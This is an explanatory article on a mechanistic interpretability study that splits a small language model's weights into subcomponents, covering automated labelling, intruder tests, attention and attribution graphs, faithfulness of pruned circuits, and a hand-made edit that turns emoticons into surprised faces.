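Suppose a subcomponent fires on 1,000 of a million tokens. The word "the" makes up 5% of the text and 6% of the firings, while "princess" appears only 50 times but accounts for 40 of the firings. "The" ranks higher by recall (6% against 4%), but "princess" ranks far higher by PMI (9.6 against 0.3) and is a much better clue to what the subcomponent does.

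The labelling model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives the rankings and the excerpts in a single prompt. The prompt also includes a brief explanation of VPD, the matrix the subcomponent belongs to and how often it fires. Each firing token in the excerpts comes with its causal importance and its subcomponent activation. The model returns an eight-word label and a short summary of its reasoning. The researchers labelled only the 10,000 subcomponents that fire most often, because the rest fire too rarely to give reliable labels.

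Random sampling shows how a subcomponent normally behaves, whereas the strongest examples alone might all come from one unusual kind of text. But 30 random excerpts can easily miss a rare function. If a second function accounts for 5% of the firings, there is a 21% chance that none of the excerpts shows it. If it accounts for 2%, the chance is 55%. Even when one or two excerpts do show it, they may look like noise, and an eight-word label leaves little room for exceptions.

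### Why importance and activation suggest different labels

Bushnaq and colleagues could have chosen the excerpts by subcomponent activation instead of causal importance. They define the activation as

$$a_c=\|U_c\|\,V_c^{\top}x$$

where $x$ is the input to the weight matrix, $V_c$ the read direction and $U_c$ the write direction. The factor $\|U_c\|$, the length of the write direction, makes activations comparable between subcomponents. Without it, doubling $V_c$ and halving $U_c$ would double the activation, even though the subcomponent would still do exactly the same thing.

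A subcomponent can activate strongly without affecting the output, for example because later parts of the model suppress its effect. Interference from superposition also produces many activations that don't matter. The prompt therefore includes an instruction to rely mainly on causal importance and to treat tokens with high activation but low importance as background.

Choosing excerpts by activation or by importance could lead to different labels. For example, one subcomponent in the third layer's MLP input matrix matters mainly on verbs. In the sentence "I'd like to do something like this", its importance is 1.0 on "do" and on the first "like", where its activations are 12.7 and 19.1. On the second "like", which is not a verb, its activation is 2.9 and its importance is 0. If researchers chose excerpts by any positive activation, they would collect both uses of "like" and might label the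 subcomponent with that word. Choosing by importance leaves out the second use and suggests a label about verbs.

The adversarial search showed that subcomponents with low predicted importance can still matter in certain combinations. A label based on importance may therefore omit effects that appear only when someone also removes other subcomponents.

### Where short descriptions work and where labels fail

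Many subcomponents respond to such a clear category that a few words describe it well. Bushnaq and colleagues give these examples from the second layer's attention matrices, in descriptions of their own:

| Matrix | Subcomponent | Active on |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 218 | The word "it", with or without a capital letter |
| Key | 290 | Newlines and end-of-text tokens only |
| Value | 42 | Conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but" |
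| Value | 178 | Words for position in time and, less often, space, such as "December" and "far" |
| Output | 983 | Titles and introductions, particularly of scientific papers |

The descriptions of key subcomponents 218 and 290 are the easiest to check. A simple search can find every "it" or newline in a text, and a reader can then compare how often the subcomponent is active there and elsewhere. To check the description of output subcomponent 983, someone has to decide what counts as an introduction.

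The automated labels for two query subcomponents in the same layer, 149 and 497, were wrong. Both tend to be active just after the first token of a sequence, whatever the words are, but the labels apparently didn't reflect this. The procedure makes this kind of mistake likely because the rankings list tokens, not positions, and the only sign of position in an excerpt is unusually short text before the firing token. Adding a list of positions to the prompt would probably have made the pattern obvious.

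Another label, for subcomponent 773 in the third layer's MLP output matrix, missed part of what the subcomponent does. The subcomponent seems to matter when the model is about to predict an object pronoun, among other things. The researchers noticed the omission while studying why the model predicts "her" in "The princess lost her crown". In this case the labelling model's prompt did contain relevant evidence, since it lists the tokens that the target model predicts at the firing positions.

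The label for value subcomponent 120 in the last layer has a smaller error. The subcomponent is mostly active inside formulas written in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics. But it is also weakly active on ordinary text that often accompanies formulas, including words such as "Appendix", "proof" and "Newton", which slightly contradicts its label. Switching it off to change how the model writes formulas might therefore also affect the surrounding prose.

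Some subcomponents are hard to label. Output subcomponent 362 in the second layer is active on short passages that each seem to begin at one kind of delimiter and end at another. The researchers could not work out from the examples what the delimiters were.

Bushnaq and colleagues came across these problems while studying particular subcomponents and predictions, so the examples are weak evidence of how many of the 10,000 labels are wrong. Estimating that number would require checking a random sample.

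### How to recognise a mixed component

A mixed component may have a label that lists unrelated topics. Subcomponent 3473 in the first layer's MLP output matrix is active on female names and other text about women, but also in a range of other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones. An accurate label would have to mention both. A label that mentioned only women would fit many of the examples, but someone who relied on it to edit how the model handles gender might also damage its handling of scientific text.

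A list of unrelated topics does not prove that a component mixes several concepts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that the answer can depend on what counts as a single concept, and that researchers may find that seemingly unrelated inputs have something in common once they understand what the model does with them.

The sign of a subcomponent's activations can also reveal that it mixes functions. Which activations count as positive is arbitrary, because reversing both the read and write directions leaves the subcomponent's matrix unchanged ($(-U)(-V)^{\top}=UV^{\top}$). But the difference between its positive and negative examples is meaningful, and the labelling prompt includes a warning that the two groups may correspond to separate functions.

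A simple follow-up is to label the positive and negative examples separately. Opposite labels, such as "function words" and "content words", may describe a single distinction, while unrelated labels, such as "female names" and "chemical formulas", would suggest that the subcomponent mixes two functions. This check cannot detect two functions that have the same sign.

Ablation can reveal functions that are missing from the label. A researcher switches the subcomponent off, runs the model on a large, varied body of text, and looks for the tokens where the KL divergence from the original predictions is highest. If the label mentions only women but the predictions also change in chemistry papers, the label is incomplete. In the experiment on removing German from the model, for example, an edit also affected Italian.

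If removing a component broadly lowers performance, the component may have a general supporting role or several unrelated functions. When Bushnaq and colleagues studied how the model predicts a closing angle bracket, they found that removing output subcomponent 806 in the last layer essentially destroyed the prediction. The subcomponent seems to act as a nearly constant offset that keeps later activations at their usual size, and they don't think it encodes anything about brackets. Removing it therefore disturbs many computations at once, including the bracket prediction.

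### What triggers a unit and what it writes

Most labels describe the text that makes a unit active, which can be a poor guide to what the unit does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron is active on questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on questions about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John" to the residual stream.

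The neuron activates on text about password cracking and the Bible, which have little in common, so a label based on its triggers would make it look mixed. A label based on its output needs only one word, "John". The neuron's existing automated description covers only when the neuron is active and doesn't mention John.

The sign of a neuron's activation matters here too. Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. The John neuron has an effect only when its activation is negative, so it adds a negative multiple of its vector. Someone who interpreted the vector without checking the sign would wrongly conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

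Subcomponents have the same two sides, and how easy the write direction is to label depends on the matrix. A subcomponent in the output matrix of an MLP or attention layer writes to the residual stream, so researchers can compare its write direction with the directions that raise the probability of particular tokens. A query subcomponent only affects where the model attends, and its write direction means little without the key subcomponents it interacts with. A subcomponent in an MLP input matrix writes to the neurons, whose nonlinear function then changes the signal.

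The labelling procedure of Bushnaq and colleagues gives some evidence about a subcomponent's effect on outputs, because it lists the tokens that the target model predicts where the subcomponent fires. But these predictions come from the whole model. If one subcomponent detects verbs and another predicts "her" after some of them, "her" may appear in the first one's list even though it has nothing to do with gender. Ablation can check for this, because removing a subcomponent should make "her" less likely only if it contributes to that prediction rather than merely firing at the same time.

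Whether a label's description of the triggers or of the output matters more depends on the edit. To make the model do something new in a certain context, an editor can keep a subcomponent's read direction and replace its write direction, so the description of the triggers must be right. To stop the model from producing something, the editor needs to know what the subcomponent writes. If the John neuron's label mentioned only password cracking, an editor who relied on it to remove knowledge of hacking tools could also affect the model's knowledge of the Gospel of John.

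### The intruder test

Researchers can also measure whether a unit's examples belong together before anyone writes a label. In the intruder test, which is the odd-excerpt test that Cao and colleagues used, a judge model sees five excerpts and tries to pick the one on which the unit isn't active. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

For VPD subcomponents, Bushnaq and colleagues chose the examples by causal importance. They picked intruders with a similar density of active tokens so that the judge couldn't identify them just by comparing the number of active tokens in each excerpt.

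The scores rose sharply when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1 instead of counting every value above zero. With the 0.1 threshold, VPD subcomponents did about as well as per-layer and cross-layer transcoders trained in the usual way, and better than transcoders trained to match the model's final predictions. The researchers consider the threshold justified because dropping the small importances hardly changes how well the decomposed model predicts text. However, the subcomponents look much less coherent when the examples include weak firings.

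Correcting for guessing makes such scores easier to interpret. If the judge recognises the intruder in a share $k$ of cases and guesses in the rest, its score is $k+0.2(1-k)$. Cao and colleagues measured 37% for VPD on a matrix from GPT-2 small, which corresponds to recognising the intruder about 21% of the time. They measured 62% for their own method on a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, which corresponds to about 53%.

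The test is not very good at detecting mixed units. Suppose a subcomponent serves two unrelated functions equally often, and the judge sees four random examples of it along with an intruder that fits neither function. Half the time, three examples show one function and one shows the other, so the lone example and the intruder both look out of place and the judge must guess between them. The rest of the time, all four show the same function or there are two of each, and only the intruder has no match. A perfect judge would therefore score 75%, even though a subcomponent with two functions could not be more evenly mixed.

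A high score also doesn't show that the model learned anything meaningful. Text has many regularities, so even a random direction in the activations may respond mostly to program code or to one language. Researchers therefore need to know how random directions or an untrained model would score on the same test.

### Testing the label itself

The intruder test doesn't involve the label, so a unit can pass even if its label is wrong. A more direct test is to give someone only the label and ask them to predict what the unit does. Tigges and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, tried this on neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger language model than the one decomposed with VPD. Their descriptions were written by AI agents that ran experiments on each neuron instead of reading one fixed set of examples.

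In a detection test, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy comparison, because even a vague description such as "scientific writing" would rule out most random text. A harder test would use passages that are similar to the true examples but don't activate the neuron.

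High accuracy can also be misleading for units that are rarely active. Suppose a unit is active in one passage out of 1,000, and a judge is right 95% of the time both for passages that activate it and for passages that don't. Among 1,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick about one and wrongly pick about 50, so only about 2% of the passages it picked would activate the unit.

A simulation test requires a more detailed description. The judge uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers put the predicted values into the model in place of the real ones. They then measure how much this repairs the damage caused by ablating the neuron. Where the neurons were strongly active, the predicted values repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired in this setup. This is stronger evidence than detection, because the description has to be precise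 enough to support the model's computation. But the result covers only strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues found to be the most important to the model and the easiest to describe.

A similar test would suit VPD subcomponents. A judge could use the label to predict which tokens a subcomponent matters on, and researchers could then ablate it on all the other tokens. If the label is complete, the model's predictions should barely change. This would expose gaps like the pronoun function left out of subcomponent 773's label, which a judge could overlook if it only had to recognise typical examples.

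Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to write new texts, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions identify real triggers, but they could still be incomplete, because a neuron with two functions would activate on a text about only one of them. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

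Researchers can also test labels by using them for a practical task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons for detecting harmful text based on their automated descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and an estimate of what each one writes. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The descriptions were thus informative enough to find useful neurons, though the result doesn't separate their contribution from that of the other two sources.

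## Components working together: attention and single predictions

Each label describes one subcomponent, but most behaviours require several. A query subcomponent cannot affect attention unless a key subcomponent matches it, and even a simple prediction, such as "her" after "The princess lost", depends on subcomponents in several layers. To study these connections, Bushnaq and colleagues split the attention scores within a layer into contributions from pairs of subcomponents. They also estimate how much each subcomponent influences those in other layers on a particular text.

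### Splitting attention into pairs

An attention head gives a score to each token it can attend to. The softmax function then converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. Adding 2 to one token's score multiplies its share, relative to any other token's, by about 7.4.

The score measures how well the current token's query vector matches the other token's key vector. VPD writes the query and key matrices as sums of subcomponents, so multiplying the two sums gives one term for each pair:

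$$s_h(t,t')=\sum_{c,\,c'}\big(V_{Q,c}^{\top}x_t\big)\,\big(U_{Q,c}^{h\,\top}R_{t-t'}\,U_{K,c'}^{h}\big)\,\big(V_{K,c'}^{\top}x_{t'}\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current token's vector and $x_{t'}$ is the vector of the token that might receive attention. The first factor measures how strongly the current token matches the read direction of query subcomponent $c$, and the last factor measures how strongly the other token matches the read direction of key subcomponent $c'$. The middle factor measures how well the two subcomponents' write directions match in head $h$. It includes a rotation $R$ that depends on the distance between the tokens, so the same pair of subcomponents can raise the score of a nearby token and lower that of a distant one.

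If the three factors are 3, 0.5 and 2, the pair adds 3 to the score. If the last factor is 0, the pair adds nothing, however strongly the current token matches the query subcomponent.

Apart from the small delta components, this split is exact. The second layer (layer 1 in the paper, counting from 0) uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs. These pairs can also describe a computation that several heads share. Most earlier research on attention took the single head as its unit, but a VPD subcomponent covers the weights of all six heads in a layer. Every query and key subcomponent in the second layer has weights in more than one head, but this is only weak evidence of shared computation, since a subcomponent may not do anything useful in each of those heads.

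### Attention to the previous token

Many language models have a head that attends mostly to the previous token. In the target model, one head in the second layer gives the previous token about 60% of its attention, and several other heads in that layer also attend to it. Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 were responsible for this behaviour. These two have the largest weights of the layer's query and key subcomponents, and they matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. Across several heads, their write directions match best at short distances between tokens and weakly or negatively at longer ones.

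To test this, the researchers ablated the layer's query subcomponents and measured the average attention at each distance. Removing subcomponent 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing other query subcomponents made no noticeable difference.

However, ablating subcomponent 316 removes all its pairs, so this test doesn't show which key subcomponent it works with. In a more specific test on example texts, the researchers deleted only the term for 316 and 329 from the attention scores, and attention to recent tokens collapsed in all the heads where it had been moderate or strong. Together, the tests are good evidence that this pair produces the behaviour and that several heads share it.

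The heads may share it because each takes different information from the previous token. The directions that the heads read from overlap about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less, which the researchers consider weak evidence for this explanation.

Query subcomponent 316 also works with key subcomponent 119, which matters on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and newlines. This pair's effect is strongest at longer distances and directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text.

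Query subcomponent 308 activates strongly on most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only after words like "it", "there" or "here". For example, it matters in "there is" but usually not in "she is". This is probably because it works mainly with key subcomponents 218, which responds to "it", and 485, which responds most strongly to "there". When neither is active, subcomponent 308 has little effect on attention.

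The two pairs partly duplicate each other, since both respond to "it is", but only the pair with 218 responds to "it" in "make it probable". Removing just one of the key subcomponents would probably leave part of the behaviour intact. The pair with 218 also sometimes makes a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Measuring influence across layers

An attribution graph shows how subcomponents influence one another as the model processes a particular text. Each node is a subcomponent at one token position, and each edge shows how strongly one node directly affects another. For a source $c'$ and a target $c$, Bushnaq and colleagues define the influence as

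$$\text{attr}(c'\to c)=\Big(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\Big)^{*}a_{c'}\,g_{c'}$$

where $a$ is the match between a subcomponent's read direction and its input, and $g$ is its causal importance. The derivative measures how much the target's activation changes when the source's activation changes slightly. If a small increase in the source raises the target by a fifth as much, and the source has an activation of 5 and an importance of 1, the influence is 1. If the source has an importance of 0, the influence is also 0.

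The asterisk means the calculation blocks any effect that passes through other subcomponents, so each edge shows only a direct effect. A direct effect can still skip layers through the residual stream.

A network may need hundreds of subcomponents to process even a short text, most of which have little to do with the prediction being explained. The researchers therefore prune the graph, keeping the subcomponents' read and write directions fixed and learning new importances for one text. One loss rewards a high probability for the chosen token, and another penalises the total importance. Subcomponents whose importance is still above zero at the end stay in the graph.

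The researchers prune in two ways. The first uses random and adversarial masks, as VPD does in training, so that the prediction has to hold when the subcomponents left out are ablated in different ways. With only one text, the researchers can't make the adversary use the same masks on many inputs, so they let it control only the subcomponents that initially had some importance on that text and give the others random masks. The second way uses the importances as masks, so every subcomponent left out of the graph is switched off.

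### The princess and her crown

In "The princess lost her crown", the target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The two pruning methods produce graphs of very different sizes, and Bushnaq and colleagues tested both graphs with three kinds of mask:

| Pruning method | Subcomponents in graph | "her" with importances as masks | "her" with random masks | "her" with adversarial masks |
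|---|---|---|---|---|
| With adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Importances as masks | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | under 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents form two pathways. One begins at "princess" with two subcomponents in the first layer's MLP, including the mixed subcomponent 3473, which responds partly to text about women. It continues through a value and an output subcomponent in the last attention layer, which move the information that the subject is female to the position of "lost". The other begins at "lost", where two subcomponents in the third layer's MLP respond to the verb and make a pronoun such as "her" more likely.

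A separate test supports the first pathway. When the researchers removed only its last subcomponent, number 281 in the output matrix, from the full model, the top prediction changed to "his". This is good evidence that the model uses the subcomponent, because the rest of the model was still working normally.

The small graph shows that six subcomponents are enough to predict "her" when everything else is off. They also predict "her" in "The lady lost her crown", with a probability of 0.895, although random masks lower this to 0.275. But the small graph doesn't explain how the complete model predicts "her". The adversary can reduce the probability to almost nothing by choosing which omitted subcomponents to switch on. The researchers conclude that the six fail to suppress other pathways that lead to different predictions.

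The large graph is a better list of what the prediction depends on, since "her" keeps a probability of 0.443 under the adversary. It is still incomplete, because the original probability was 0.586. The adversary also took only four steps, so a longer search might lower the probability further. The large graph is also not an explanation in itself. The researchers think all 150 subcomponents probably play some role, but they interpreted only the strongest pathways.

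Two details complicate the comparison. The researchers treat a probability far above the original model's as a further sign that a small graph is unfaithful, but the large graph reaches 1.000 when its importances are used as the masks. Both pruning methods reward making "her" as probable as possible rather than matching the original model's 0.586. The penalty on total importance was about 11 times heavier for the small graph, so leaving out the adversary doesn't fully explain the difference in size.

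The researchers repeated the analysis with "The prince lost his crown", where the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The large graph had 160 subcomponents, and 95 of the princess graph's 150 appeared in it at the same positions. Those 95 included the part that detects the verb but not the part that carries the female information. The small graph again had six subcomponents. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only those six, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model defaults to male pronouns unless the text contradicts them, which also fits the result of removing subcomponent 281.

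### Closing a bracket

In the text "< u , v >", the target model gives the closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547 after "v". Removing one MLP output subcomponent in the last layer lowers this to 0.158, and removing one in the third layer lowers it to 0.243. Removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then favours other closing symbols, such as a round bracket, so the two subcomponents seem to determine which kind of bracket to close rather than whether to close one.

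The pruned graph has 158 subcomponents with the adversary and 14 without it. The penalty on total importance was twice as heavy for the smaller graph. That difference is smaller than in the princess example, so this comparison of size is somewhat fairer.

This example also lets us check the pruning methods without relying on an adversary. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the second layer's five attention output subcomponents at "v" from the target model, the probability of the closing bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. They then removed the same five from the 158-subcomponent graph. With everything outside the graph switched off, the probability stayed at about 1.000, as if the five were unnecessary. With adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021, much closer to the target model's 0.015.

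### Doubts about other small circuits

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the same problem probably affects much existing research on circuits. Many methods learn a mask for each part of a network, use the masks to switch off one combination of parts, and call whatever remains the circuit, without testing other combinations.

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) learns a mask that selects which connections between parts of a transformer to keep. The other connections carry activations from an altered version of the text. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) instead trains models in which most weights are zero, then prunes them to isolate the small circuit that performs each task.

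The evidence in the VPD paper comes from a few short texts and one small model, but independent experiments support the same conclusion. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori applied the pruning method for weight-sparse models to two-layer models trained on simple stories. A circuit of about 10 nodes could do the ordinary task of predicting "he" or "she" after a sentence with a male or female name. Drori then changed the correct answers to "is" after male names and "when" after female names. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, even though there was no reason for the model to have learned this task.

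Drori also compared circuits with the models they came from. In one model, a head attended strongly to the name in the sentence, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its value nodes responded only to names. Some nodes also behaved differently in the circuit. One responded positively to male names in the original model but negatively to female names in the circuit.

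Another test used sentences with two names, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned only on sentences where the names had different genders. Many of the resulting circuits chose the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second name's, which is right on those sentences but wrong when both names have the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it can't have been relying on that rule.

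These results support the claim that a small, accurate circuit may misrepresent the model. None of them required an adversary, so they also counter the objection that circuits fail only under unrealistic ablations. However, Drori set the removed nodes to zero, while the original method sets them to their average values. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, and later wrote that averages might have given more faithful ones. Using averages for the pronoun task would have meant a circuit of about 100 nodes.

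In the online discussion, one of the VPD researchers suggested letting an adversary choose which omitted nodes to restore. Drori didn't try this, so the experiments don't show whether it would solve the problem. They also don't show how serious the problem is for edge pruning, where activations from an altered text may disturb the network less than zeros do.

Requiring a circuit to contain everything important can also make it harder to understand. Drori checked whether circuits included the 20 nodes whose removal did the most damage, and all the circuits tested scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and may only have kept other activations at their usual size, much like output subcomponent 806 in the bracket example. A faithful circuit may have to include such nodes even though they do little to explain the behaviour.

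Adversarial masks address only one source of error. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a toy model of logical functions whose true circuits are known. A cross-layer transcoder can replace the model's multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gives the same results. The resulting circuit correctly predicts the model's behaviour but misrepresents how the model computes it.

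### Why a graph is not yet the algorithm

An attribution graph shows how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular text, but not the rule that connects them, so nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore call their explanations incomplete.

Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(a+b-5)$ from two subcomponent activations, $a=3$ and $b=4$. The output is 2. If both subcomponents have an importance of 1, the formula gives them influences of 3 and 4, yet removing either one lowers the output by 2, to zero. The graph doesn't show that the neuron needs both signals to activate, or what would happen if $a$ were 1. A researcher needs the function itself to predict the neuron's behaviour on other texts.

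These functions should be easy to find for query, key, value and MLP input subcomponents, which receive linear combinations of earlier signals, apart from a step that rescales each token's vector. They are harder to find for MLP output subcomponents, because each one reads from many neurons, and each neuron may combine signals from many input subcomponents nonlinearly.

In a preliminary check, the researchers estimated how often pairs of MLP input subcomponents act strongly on the same neurons at the same token. Most pairs overlapped very little. Many of the strong overlaps were between subcomponents in the same component, or involved a few subcomponents that overlap with nearly all the others. This suggests that one could study much of an MLP in small groups of subcomponents. However, the researchers call the measure crude, and it doesn't show how much each overlap affects the output. The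 second layer's MLP had particularly many strong overlaps, which the researchers think may mean that VPD decomposed that layer badly.

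## Editing one component by hand: the emoticon experiment

Editing is another way to test whether subcomponents are real parts of a model's computation. Someone who knows what a subcomponent reads and writes should be able to predict the effect of changing it. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on the 67-million-parameter model by rewriting one subcomponent so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face.

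The model processes an emoticon such as ":)", ";)", "=)" or "XD" as two or more tokens, the first of which forms the eyes. The researchers wanted the model to predict the letter "o" after the eyes, as in ":o", and to behave as before everywhere else.

A rule about tokens, such as "always predict 'o' after a colon", cannot do this because the same characters have other uses. Colons appear in times such as "12:30", semicolons separate clauses, and equals signs are common in code. The edit therefore has to act on the model's activations, which carry information about the surrounding text as well as the current character.

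### Choosing a subcomponent

Bushnaq and colleagues found six suitable subcomponents in the third layer's MLP output matrix (layer 2 in the paper): 1672, 2359, 2623, 3290, 3327 and 3382. All six activate on the first characters of emoticons and hardly at all elsewhere, even on the same characters in other contexts. The model thus already distinguishes emoticons from other uses of these characters, so the edit only has to change how the model responds to emoticons.

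The researchers picked number 2359 and don't say why they preferred it to the other five. Its automated label in the web version by Bushnaq and colleagues is "punctuation marks starting an emoticon". This describes only what triggers the subcomponent, while the labels of the other five also mention the completions they help to predict. Only the trigger matters here, because the edit replaces the write direction and leaves the trigger unchanged. The other five subcomponents were not edited, so they presumably still promoted the usual completions, and the new output had to outweigh them.

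### Replacing the write direction

To predict the next token, the model compares its final vector with an output direction for each token in the vocabulary, called its unembedding direction. The better the match, the higher the token's logit. Adding the unembedding direction for "o" to the residual stream should therefore make "o" more likely.

If $U$ is the subcomponent's write direction, $V$ its read direction and $u_o$ the output direction for "o", the edit replaces $U$ with $-\alpha u_o/\|u_o\|$. The new weight matrix is

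$$W' = W-\Big(U+\alpha\frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}\Big)V^{\top}$$

The $U$ in the brackets removes the old write direction, and the other term inserts the new one. Since $V$ doesn't change, the subcomponent still responds to the same inputs.

The minus sign is necessary because the match between the input and this read direction, $V^{\top}x$, is negative on emoticons. If the match is −2 and $\alpha$ is 3, the edited subcomponent adds $(-3)\times(-2)=6$ times the unit-length "o" direction to the residual stream. Without the minus sign, the edit would make "o" less likely on emoticons. The minus sign also means that the edit makes "o" less likely on any input where the match is positive.

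The scale factor $\alpha$ sets the length of the new write direction, and so how strongly the subcomponent promotes "o". Bushnaq and colleagues tried several values and used 3 for their example texts. Doubling $\alpha$ doubles what the subcomponent adds on emoticons, but also on every other token where it is slightly active.

VPD's training does little to prevent that side effect. The masks only weaken the old write direction, so training never tests a new one. A weak activation that was harmless before the edit may therefore cause errors afterwards, especially if $\alpha$ is large.

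### Two measures of off-target effects

Bushnaq and colleagues measured success by the average probability of "o" on tokens where subcomponent 2359 is active. They measured off-target effects by the KL divergence between the original and edited models, in two ways. The nearby measure covers the 20 tokens on either side of a token where the subcomponent is causally important, in 50 examples kept out of training. The global measure covers all tokens where the subcomponent is not causally important, in samples from the whole dataset.

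The nearby measure can rise for two reasons. The subcomponent may be slightly active on neighbouring tokens, so the edit directly changes the predictions there. Tokens after the emoticon may also attend to it in the last layer and receive the altered signal, though tokens before it cannot, because tokens in this model do not attend to later ones.

The measures count predicting "o" as a success where the subcomponent is important and as an off-target effect where it is unimportant, whether or not the text there is an emoticon. They therefore don't show what share of all emoticons the edit changes, although Goodfire describes the edited model as predicting every emoticon as a shocked face.

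They also don't single out ordinary colons and semicolons, which the edit is supposed to leave alone. A broad average can hide damage to specific cases like these. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) edited the output vectors of individual MLP neurons to stop models from reproducing memorised passages. In a 7-billion-parameter model, up to five updates per passage changed accuracy on general tasks by less than 0.4 percentage points. But in tests on other texts where the same tokens were the right prediction, the edits did damage in 19% of cases. A similar test for the emoticon edit would measure the divergence on colons and semicolons outside emoticons.

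### Comparison with LoRA

As a baseline, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRAs on the same weight matrix, using either 10 or 947 examples. Each example was a token where subcomponent 2359 is important, plus the 20 tokens on either side, for a total of about 400 tokens in the small set and 39,000 in the large one. Training rewarded the LoRA for predicting "o" after the emoticon's first token and penalised it for changing the model's predictions on the rest of the example.

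The researchers varied the weight of this penalty for the LoRAs and the scale factor $\alpha$ for the manual edit. This let them compare how much off-target change each method caused for a given probability of "o":

| LoRA training examples | Fewer nearby effects | Fewer global effects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | LoRA | Manual edit |
| 947 | LoRA | LoRA |

The LoRA with 10 examples probably did worse globally because its penalty covered only about 400 tokens, all close to emoticons. Nothing in its training discouraged changes to the model's behaviour on other kinds of text. The larger set was also drawn from text around emoticons, but it was apparently varied enough to keep the LoRA from harming the model's behaviour elsewhere.

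The manual edit is a rank-one change to the matrix. A LoRA on the same matrix could learn exactly this change, and with enough suitable data it should find one at least as good. It is therefore unsurprising that the LoRA trained on 947 examples beat the manual edit. More interestingly, the manual edit, chosen by reading a label and applying a formula, did better on general text than a LoRA trained on 10 examples.

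The edit needed no training of its own, but the decomposition behind it took about 13 billion tokens of training. That effort is easier to justify if many edits use the same decomposition. For emoticons alone, training a LoRA would be much less work, since a simple text search can find plenty of examples.

The LoRAs also depended on the decomposition, because the researchers used subcomponent 2359 to find the training examples. This gave the LoRAs clean examples that someone without a decomposition would have had to collect, but it also favoured the manual edit, because the subcomponent defined the task. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using a decomposition and doesn't show how well a researcher could do without one.

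Bushnaq and colleagues call the investigation very preliminary and the example cherry-picked. They chose emoticons because a few of the model's subcomponents seemed to handle only emoticons. The experiment shows that such an edit can work, but not how often it would work for behaviours that depend on mixed or widely shared subcomponents. The researchers think this kind of editing is most promising when labelled data for a LoRA is hard to obtain, or when people want to understand the edit.

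### The last layer and possible improvements

The third layer's output passes through one more layer before the model makes its prediction. The researchers suspect that this layer's response to the added "o" direction causes some of the off-target effects.

Measurements on another model make this plausible. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added directions to the residual stream of a 12-layer model at different depths and measured the cosine similarity between each added direction and the resulting change at the end of the model. For most kinds of direction, the similarity was higher the later Oskin added them. Output directions of tokens were the exception. Adding them just before the last layer, instead of slightly earlier, lowered the similarity by 0.122. Oskin concludes that the last layer reads such directions and responds to them. The emoticon edit also adds this kind of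 direction just before the last layer.

However, adding a direction late in the network has little effect at other token positions. When Oskin added a direction before the last layer, the typical change at other positions was 4% as large as the change where it was added. For directions added before the first layer, the figure was 40%. If the four-layer model behaves similarly, the emoticon edit's effects on nearby text come mostly from the subcomponent activating weakly on other tokens.

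Bushnaq and colleagues suggest looking for a write direction that still promotes "o" strongly but disturbs the last layer as little as possible. More generally, an edit could avoid interfering with other subcomponents by taking their directions into account. Another problem is that adding the output direction for "o" also promotes any token with a similar direction. Hakimi and colleagues reduce this problem in their neuron edits by calculating the update that changes one token's score while changing the others as little as possible.

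Another proposal combines the two methods by training a LoRA whose read or write direction must match that of a chosen subcomponent. In the emoticon example, one could keep the read direction of subcomponent 2359 and train only the 768 numbers in the write direction, compared with 3,840 for an ordinary rank-one LoRA on this matrix. The researcher would still know which inputs trigger the edit, and training would find a write direction that works well with the last layer.

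Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest trying more complicated changes in behaviour. These may need many edits, whose side effects can add up. When Hakimi and colleagues applied their edits for 50 passages to the same model, its perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy) rose by 1.3 from 16.6. After 100 passages it had risen by 53 on average, and the increase depended heavily on the order of the edits.

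### Swapping two write directions

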